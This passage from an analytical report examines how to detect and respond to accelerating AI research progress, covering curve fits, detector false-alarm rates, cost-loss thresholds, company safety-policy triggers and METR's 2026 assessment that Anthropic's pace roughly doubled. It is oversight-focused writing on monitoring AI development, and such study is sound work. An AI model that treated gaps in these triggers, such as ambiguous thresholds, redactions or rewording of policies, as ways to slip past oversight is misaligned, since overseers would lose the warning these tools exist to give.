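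The reasoning split gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the three measures that had sped up. The single straight line did best for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on working within WeirdML's tight limits.

To test how much the rankings depended on a few models, Epoch AI removed single observations or blocks of data and compared the curves again. Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not establish an exact growth rate. This uncertainty matters for forecasts because the reasoning split implies one step up to a new steady pace, while a hyperbolic curve implies that progress will keep getting faster.

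The reasoning split also relies on hindsight. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, nobody could be sure that this was the right place to divide the data, so a warning system running then would have had to detect the break without using that split.

### Dating the change

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found the April 2024 break date without using the label. It fitted two connected lines to the ECI scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet and kept the one with the smallest errors. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, 90% of the ratios of the later slope to the earlier one were between 1.3 and 3.1, and 90% of the break dates were between March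 2023 and August 2024.

Even the latest of those dates is before the release of o1-preview, but reasoning models could still be responsible, because the method could not represent a sudden jump. If scores jump and the slope rises at the same time, two connected lines have to bend earlier to reach the new level. Epoch AI's later fit has two separate lines, with slopes of 6 and 14 points a year and a gap of nearly 5 points at the changeover. If the second line is extended backwards, it meets the first about 5/8 of a year before the changeover, in early 2024. A break in April 2024 is therefore roughly what a jump that September would produce.

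These published figures can replace the invented ones in the delay formula. The slope rose by 7.1 points a year, there were about 4.3 record-setting models a year, and the scores scattered around the fitted lines by about 2.9 points. With a known baseline and A at 100, the delay is about a year, compared with seven months for the invented figures, mainly because the slope changed by only half as much. Having to estimate the baseline from only 2.3 years of data before the break raises the delay to about 22 months.

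The actual data give a similar result. In December 2025, 20 months after the break, the two-line fit was about 100 times as likely as the single line. Some agreement is expected, because the same data supplied the inputs. The ratio also overstates the case for the two-line fit, because Epoch AI chose the break date and second slope to suit the data. The standard penalty for those two extra choices reduces the ratio to 13.5.

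The public record shows a similar delay. In early 2025, METR suggested that growth in time horizons might have sped up during 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this relied on only six data points. METR's January 2026 update supported the suggestion, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves followed in April, two years after the estimated break. At 1.85 times the old pace, AI had made as much progress in those two years as it would previously have made in about 3.7.

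### A detector tried on simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a detector could find a simulated acceleration. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, made model capabilities improve faster from a date they chose, and calculated the scores an observer would see. The detector estimated capabilities from these scores and fitted two lines to the estimates for the best models. It reported an acceleration if the second line was steep enough relative to the first.

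With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model accelerated. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 that the delay formula predicts. The formula also predicts that a quadrupling should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, but in the simulations it took only slightly less time. This may be because the detector needed a minimum number of new models before it could fit a second line.

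Two to three months is too optimistic for the real frontier. The paper's example assumes that 60 models appear each year, before the analysis selects the best, and that they scatter around the trend by only one or two months' worth of progress. Real record-setting models have been much rarer, and before April 2024 the scatter was about four months' worth.

The detector was also quick partly because it raised alarms so easily. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it signaled an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and record length. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, a 38% false positive rate would give its alarms a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6, far below the 100 in the earlier examples.

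On real data, the same method dated the change to April 2024 and estimated a speed multiple of 1.95. This was just short of the detector's threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. A threshold of 2 will miss a true doubling about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the multiple to about 1.7.

Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for investigation, and suggest that methods from sequential testing, the field that includes the CUSUM, could make it more reliable. Such methods would let the detector's designers set the false alarm rate in advance, but because only a few models set records each year, detecting an acceleration would probably take much longer than three months.

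## Setting the alarm and deciding what it triggers

A detector can show that AI progress has probably sped up, but not what anyone should do about it. That decision requires an estimate of how likely a change is, a threshold for the estimate, and an action to take once the estimate passes the threshold. If the forecast chance of ice tonight is 30%, a council that grits its roads above 20% will send out its trucks, while a council with quieter roads and a 50% threshold won't, even though both accept the forecast.

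### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists set such thresholds with the cost-loss rule. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and if it does happen, acting avoids a loss of L. With a probability of p, the expected saving is pL, so acting is worthwhile when

p > C/L.

If gritting costs £20,000 and prevents £100,000 of damage on an icy night, the council should grit when the chance of ice is above 20%. If gritting prevents only £50,000 of that damage, the threshold rises to 40%.

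Each action has its own threshold for the probability that AI progress has accelerated. Suppose an outside audit of an AI developer costs 1 unit and, if progress has accelerated, avoids 10 units of harm by giving governments and safety teams more time to prepare. The audit is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. A halt to development that costs 60 units and avoids 100 is worthwhile only above 60%.

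These numbers are invented, and there are no agreed figures for a real halt. Two people could agree on the speed multiple and still disagree about a halt because they put different values on L. Someone who thinks runaway AI progress could kill everyone will set L so high that a halt seems worthwhile at a probability of 5% or less. Someone who expects other developers to carry on will set it much lower, because a halt at one company would then avoid little harm.

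### How much to believe an alarm

The probability that an alarm is right depends on how likely an acceleration was beforehand. Suppose that chance is 10%, and the detector catches 90% of real accelerations but also sounds in 10% of cases where nothing has changed. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm would have a 50% chance of being right.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
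|---|---|---|---|
| Real acceleration | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No change | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 180 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 50% chance of acceleration, even though the detector is 90% accurate both when research is accelerating and when it isn't. That chance is well above the 10% threshold for an audit but below the 60% threshold for a halt.

The same calculation works with odds. The odds before the alarm are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the alarm's likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.1 = 9, makes them even. The detector that Ho and colleagues tried on simulated data had a likelihood ratio of at most 2.6, which would raise a 10% chance to only about 22%. A ratio of 100 would raise the same 10% chance to 92%.

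An audit is useful partly because it changes this probability. If the auditors are as reliable as the detector and their errors are independent of the detector's, a positive finding raises the chance of acceleration from 50% to 90%, enough to justify the halt, and a negative finding lowers it to 10%. But if the auditors rely on the same benchmark scores as the detector, they will mostly repeat its mistakes, and their finding should hardly change the probability.

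The starting figure of 10% is a judgement too. Someone who started at 50% because AI already does much of the research would reach 90% after the first alarm. Whoever runs the alarm should publish the starting probability in advance, or they could adjust it later to reach the decision they prefer.

### The Sahm rule

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send money to households automatically at the start of a recession, without waiting for Congress to agree on a response. The payments needed a trigger that anyone could check. The Sahm rule starts them when

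latest three-month average of the unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

Averaging over three months reduces the noise in the monthly figures. Comparing the result with a recent low avoids having to decide what a normal unemployment rate is.

The rule detects a recession that has already begun, which is early enough for payments. With the figures available at the time, it would have triggered in the spring of 2008, more than six months before the NBER committee announced the recession. From 1970 until 2024, it triggered early in every American recession and at no other time. This record is less impressive than it looks, because Sahm already knew about all but one of those recessions when designing the rule.

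In July 2024, the three-month average was 4.13% and the earlier low was 3.60%, which gave a reading of 0.53. No recession followed. Sahm had proposed first-year payments of 0.7% of GDP. Congress had never adopted the scheme, but if it had, the false alarm would have triggered roughly $200 billion in payments to households during an expansion.

Sahm said at the time that the reading probably overstated the danger. Immigration had enlarged the workforce, so part of the rise in unemployment came from new job seekers rather than layoffs. The formula does not distinguish between these causes, just as a speed multiple does not distinguish between progress that sped up because of AI assistance and progress that sped up because a company bought more chips. Officials with the power to override the rule could have stopped the payments in 2024, but they could also have delayed them in a real recession,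 which Sahm wanted to prevent. An automatic trigger therefore suits responses that do limited harm when the alarm is false.

### Graded alerts

Public health agencies often use several alert levels rather than a single threshold. In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) used six alert phases for pandemic influenza. Phase 5 meant that a new virus was spreading between people in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6 meant that it was also causing community outbreaks in another region. After swine flu appeared that spring, the WHO declared phase 5 on 29 April and phase 6 on 11 June.

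Both declarations were correct by the WHO's definitions, but the phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how severe the disease was. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, although how much vaccine they needed also depended on severity. The disease turned out to be milder than planners had feared, and France, which had ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated only about 6 million people. In 2013, the WHO separated its global phases from the decisions of individual countries.

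The WHO's more general alarm, the public health emergency of international concern, had only one level. On 22 and 23 January 2020, the WHO's expert committee was divided over whether Covid-19 qualified. Several members thought it was too early for such an all-or-nothing declaration, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. The WHO declared the emergency on 30 January.

Graded alarm levels allow modest measures to start while the evidence is still weak, so experts can give a warning without committing everyone to the most demanding response. But every extra level needs its own definition and can produce its own false alarms. People may also stop paying attention to lower levels that are in force most of the time.

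### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have written triggers of their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. In the version that took effect in July 2026, AI crosses this threshold if it becomes able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

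The definition of dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without significant help from AI. Second, the doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", so that the continuing trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

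Doubling here means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. According to Anthropic, readers of an earlier version pointed out that its wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a much lower bar, since doubling the overall pace may require researchers to become five or more times as productive.

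The baseline is open to dispute because the policy does not fix the date when AI's help became significant. A rate counts as extended only if it lasted for at least three model generations, so a single burst of progress cannot raise the threshold. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models gained 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards. If the baseline is the earlier period, the threshold is 12 points a year, and the industry has already passed it. If the later period also counts as progress without much AI help, the threshold is 28 points a year.

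The July version also settled a question about progress that AI speeds up while something else slows it down. The table shows three cases, with the fastest past pace set at 1.

| Pace expected without AI | Actual pace | Compared with the past | Compared with the expected pace | Doubled on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | No |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |

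In the first case, AI has made progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, but something else has slowed research, so progress is no faster than before. Anthropic does not count this case, because if the slowdown keeps offsetting AI's help, the trend should continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable if the slowdown is permanent. But if a temporary chip shortage caused it, the pace could double soon after the shortage ended, and a trigger based on this definition would have given no warning. Publishing comparisons with both the earlier pace and the expected pace without AI would show the danger earlier.

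### How much proof, and who decides

The policy doesn't specify how long the new pace must last or how confident Anthropic must be that it has reached it. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true multiple is above 2 is just under half. That is enough if a doubling only has to be plausible, but not if it has to be more likely than not. If Anthropic had to be 95% confident, the central estimate would need to be about 2.8. This ambiguity makes it easier for Cotra to conclude that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold while the company says only that it may do so soon.

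The standard for the cause is clearer. Automation only has to be a plausible explanation, which suits an early warning because firm evidence about causes tends to come late. Anthropic can also act on a forecast before it has the scores, because the wording is "observe or expect". But the company produces both the forecast and most of the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It objected to a small staff survey whose summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", and asked for more leading indicators.

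Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They also propose policy changes, which the board must approve. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

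In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. He would prefer them to keep to the original wording despite some drawbacks, because advance commitments are meant to prevent later rationalisation. But a company that could never relax a rule would have good reason to write only weak ones. A compromise is to let changes take effect only after a delay, so that a new definition cannot cancel an alarm that has already gone off.

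Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue goals in its public safety roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, but does not require it to stop development. The goals include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work for AI to check for problems, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. At least one outside expert must also review the risk reports. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

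Most of these measures require few enough resources that the cost-loss rule justifies starting them well before anyone has established a doubling. Logging and outside review would be worthwhile at a speed multiple of 1.5, or at a modest probability that the multiple has reached 2. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

### OpenAI and Google

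OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches a stronger response to a higher threshold. At its "Critical" level for self-improvement, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The leading indicator for this level is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

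A lower level, "High", applies when AI helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. It requires stronger security but no halt. An internal advisory group recommends what to do at each level, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would be two and a half years of progress, not counting progress made while reaching that pace. The framework also doesn't define a generation of models or "several months". The essay proposes a halt once METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. This trigger would not need a baseline or an estimated slope, but it would detect a level of ability rather than an acceleration. METR would also need to add much longer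 tasks to its tests.

OpenAI's wording may change because the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The acceleration level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies when a model has helped to make AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates, but the framework doesn't put a number on "substantially". Google would then tighten security and require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk work. Further development could continue. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

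| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required pace | 2 times the baseline | 5 times the baseline | "Substantially" faster |
| Baseline | Fastest extended pace without much AI help, and the expected pace | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Duration | Not stated | Several months | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance bodies |
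| Main response | Safety research, monitoring and outside review | Halt until safeguards are specified | Tighter security and a safety case |

Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a model does not pass a critical level between assessments. Suppose the critical level were 180 on a capability index and Google assessed its models every six months. At 14 points a year, models would gain 7 points between assessments, so the alert threshold should be 173. If the pace doubled, they would gain 14 points and the threshold should be 166. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. An estimate of the speed multiple would therefore be useful even to a company that never uses it to trigger a halt.

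### A specimen trigger

The trigger below settles in advance most of what the company versions leave undecided. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real panel would set the probabilities from its own cost-loss ratios.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Data | Each quarter, an independent evaluator scores the developer's best internal model on a fixed set of private benchmarks |
| Baseline | 15 points a year, from a stated past period |
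| Window | The slope of a line fitted to the last 12 months of scores |
| Audit | At least a 20% chance that the speed multiple is above 1.5: outside auditors start within two weeks and report within 60 days |
| Safeguards | At least a 50% chance that it is above 1.5: tighter security, and human approval for large experiments by AI agents |
| Pause | At least a 70% chance that it is above 2 in two quarters running, and auditors find automation a plausible main cause: no larger training runs for 90 days |
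| Decision-maker | A panel with no financial stake, which can cancel a response only by publishing its reasons |
| Changes | New rules apply only after six months |

Suppose the evaluator estimates a speed multiple of 1.8, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 2.5. Without other information, the true multiple has about an 86% chance of being above 1.5 and about a 26% chance of being above 2. The developer would face an audit and extra safeguards but no pause. A panel that started out sceptical would reach lower probabilities, so the rules should specify the starting assumption.

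The trigger could still give a false alarm. If one unusually strong model raised the scores by 10 points and progress then continued at the old pace, six months later the fitted slope would reach 30 points a year. The speed multiple would be 2.0, and the developer would have to add safeguards because of a one-off jump. The multiple would return to 1 once the jump was more than 12 months old.

It could also respond too late. If the pace tripled, the fitted slope would take nearly seven months to reach the pause level, assuming the same margin of error as in the example, and waiting for the second quarterly reading would add three more. In those ten months, AI would make as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old pace. If the pace settled at exactly double, there might never be a pause, because the estimates would centre on 2 and the estimated chance that the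 pace had more than doubled would stay near 50%.

A general index could also miss a model that is mainly good at research. *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above the company's other models on the AECI, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that the company did not give Model 2 the full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. The panel could catch such a model by also starting an audit after a large rise in research-task scores, although this would produce more false alarms.

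## A test case: the acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

The best test of these tools so far comes from Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Nobody could have known this when the acceleration began, because the evidence came out over the next thirteen months in staff surveys, benchmark scores and official reports, and some of it was misleading.

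### The first surveys

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *wunan's Shortform*, on LessWrong, passed on a commentary about the model's system card. The model had come close to the top score on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, and heavy users of AI at the company reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. Taken at face value, these figures meant that progress was ahead of even the most aggressive published scenarios. Most readers discounted them because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed. That was reasonable, but outsiders were left with tests that could barely register further improvement and a survey that few people trusted.

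In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, whose median uplift was again 2x and whose mean was 2.5x. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. But with a sample this small, there would have been a 5% chance of finding no one who thought it could, even if 17% of comparable staff did.

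METR criticised the survey in May for its size, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted it because its own later tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a major field of research, as did the absence of public reports of the model doing so. By then, the change that METR later dated to October was seven months old.

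### Mythos Preview and its rival explanations

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd estimated from Anthropic's own capability index that it represented about six months of progress in two, a speed multiple of 3. The title of *Over eight months of progress in two* implies a multiple above 4. Todd also noted that a full release might take another month. With only one model to measure, using that later date would lower Todd's multiple from 3 to 2, because the six months of progress would have taken three months.

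One possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, suggesting it was about five times the size. *Over eight months of progress in two* gave a guess of about 10^27 operations for the training run, and cited leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier above the Opus models. A company can't repeat a fivefold increase every two months, so progress might soon have slowed again. However, a run of 10^27 operations, though a large jump for Anthropic, would have roughly matched Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute across the industry.

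Anthropic might also have been catching up. Its models had trailed the best on the public index, and closing a gap is easier when competitors have shown what is possible. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a larger training run, catching up, or luck.

A more optimistic reading was that AI had begun to learn general skills of planning and correcting its own errors. If so, a model that could manage a task lasting several weeks might soon manage one lasting several months, and time horizons would grow faster and faster. One of Todd's readers objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature alone isn't necessarily ready to guide a project of a million lines.

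The remaining possible explanation was the feedback loop itself. In a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. No respondents had held either view in February, and a split of five against none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if opinion had not changed. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed them further with the respondents. Todd's main objection was that researchers had built Mythos with help from earlier models, and that this help seemed too small to explain a tripled pace.

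The writer Ramez Naam doubted that there was an acceleration to explain. He converted Anthropic's scores to the public index to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google, and found that Mythos scored about 161, roughly on the industry's existing trend. Todd had heard that even this score was slightly too high, because Anthropic had reportedly set its scale by giving 130 points to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the public index gives 130 to the original. Such an error matters for comparisons between companies, but much less for Anthropic's own speed multiple, because shifting or stretching the whole scale affects the old and new slopes equally.

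In May, Todd concluded that an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell. The delay formula for slope changes supports this caution. In the earlier example, a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year took about seven months to detect with a known baseline. With only the nineteen months of earlier data that METR later used, it would take about eleven months. If the acceleration began in October 2025, clear evidence should have appeared between May and September 2026.

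### The August risk report

In July, Kwa (2026) published an estimate, based on code output, that researcher uplift at Anthropic was above 2x. Kwa warned that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no human other than Kwa had.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence because models had exhausted its best task-based tests, according to a security blog's guide to the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's public position was that AI assistance had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

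METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

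The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If the errors were symmetric, there would be a nearly even chance that the true value exceeded 2, but readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed that the chance was small. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly passed its early-warning threshold.

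The next public figure was in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. A lower bound of 1.5 is compatible with a doubling, but readers can't infer from it how likely a doubling is.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

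Bot Mutiny reports the main estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed multiple |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

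The 95% interval reflects noise in the scores under one method of analysis, while the range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Every figure in the table is above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling. The overall judgement also draws on data that METR could not publish.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

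Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redactions removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help competitors do the same. But without the redacted material, the public can check the 1.9 figure only roughly and the 80% figure hardly at all.

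### Objections to the doubling

METR acknowledged that the baseline might have been unusually slow. The recent slope is about 29 points a year, so if the normal pace were 20 points instead of 15, the multiple would fall to 1.45. METR's baseline covered nineteen months, but within days summaries of the finding were describing it less precisely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compared the pace with that of a year earlier, and Cotra compared it with the previous twelve months.

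Another objection is that the estimates cover well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. METR considered the link to wider real-world ability uncertain and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were nearing saturation. When strong models get nearly everything right on most tests, their scores depend on the few hard tests that remain.

Analysts also disagree about which way benchmark training biases the result. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its AECI scores. METR offered nearly the opposite explanation for the lower all-developer estimate, that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It also suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low.

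In METR's own evaluations of public models, published on 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues also found rapid improvement in the skills relevant to AI research. Anthropic does not control these tests, so the whole trend is unlikely to be an artefact of its benchmarks, although the results don't confirm a multiple of 1.9.

The all-developer estimate of 1.4 partly supports Naam. Anthropic's progress looks much less dramatic when measured against the industry, as one would expect if part of it was catching up. But 1.4 still indicates some acceleration, whereas in April a single model on the old trend had suggested none. METR's figure of about 2 describes one company, not the pace of AI in general.

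The concern about redactions is harder to answer. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR also has an interest in keeping its access to AI companies, and it disclosed that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

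However, METR does not seem to have set out to find a doubling. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Private evidence is more convincing when it changes the minds of the people who see it than when it confirms what they expected. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone outside the arrangement read the full version.

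### Why progress sped up

The evidence about what caused the acceleration is much weaker than the evidence that it happened. nostalgebraist makes the strongest case against attributing it to AI assistance. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement roughly doubled. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at different times, and the pace of the industry frontier did not double twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still poor then, so Anthropic may simply have been late to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

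One piece of evidence against this is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before October. Still, it could have used the method on a small scale first and expanded it later in the year.

METR's distinction between the start of the acceleration and its continuation is also compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation. A better training method could have raised the pace in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it high in 2026, after the easiest gains from that method had run out. The timing makes a combination like this likely. Models take months to develop, so tools that researchers received in November could not have improved a model released that month.

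A one-off improvement in training should put capability scores on a steeper but straight line, whereas AI assistance should make the line keep getting steeper, because each better model should help to build the next one faster. dprkay suspects that the multiple was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would favour AI assistance, but accepts that noise could produce the same pattern. Scores from several more models should make it clearer which explanation is right.

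Hiring may have contributed too. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor and the other called it one of the two biggest. In another quotation, a researcher favours an explanation based on a non-AI factor, but Anthropic redacted what that factor was.

Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit by not accounting for growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company also has good reason to buy more chips for experiments when its researchers become more productive. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

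A rough calculation shows why the share falls so far. If research labour and experimental compute grow by the same factor, then with Tadepalli's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, labour accounts for 55% of their joint effect on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80% describes that joint effect, AI labour accounts for 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still caused the purchase. But the difference matters for policy, because restricting experimental compute could slow research considerably. By the same calculation, it supplied 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% of the speed-up. Tadepalli favours regulation of that kind.

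Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates both of these questions from a third, whether faster progress will lead to still faster progress. Davidson divides this feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one link is stronger than before. Someone who denies that AI labour caused the speed-up should conclude that research effort improves models more than expected, as it did with reinforcement learning.

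Davidson became much more confident that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. The doubling counts against the view that scarce compute would cancel out almost any gain in labour, since Davidson assumes that labour growth accelerated while compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right that experimental compute also expanded, this evidence is weaker, because nobody has yet seen the effect of a surge in labour without one in compute.

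### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires the pace to double, with automation as a plausible main cause, and METR had found that the pace had about doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, so the argument relies on the public version of the assessment.

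METR's central estimates narrowly support Cotra on the comparison with Anthropic's past pace. They are less favourable on the policy's other comparison, with the pace expected without AI. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI has made progress 2/1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. With Tadepalli's lower share of 44%, the figure is about 1.3.

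This also helps reconcile two statements that seemed to conflict. In August, Anthropic said research was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November, METR said models were improving about twice as fast as in the past. Both could be right if something besides AI also raised the pace.

Cotra's conclusion is still defensible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. With AI assistance growing and no obvious bottleneck ahead, a forecast that the figure would rise from 1.7 to 2 within months would be enough. By early November, Anthropic had taken a similar position, telling investors that it might imminently meet the threshold.

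### How the indicators performed

The table compares when each signal changed with when outsiders could have known about it.

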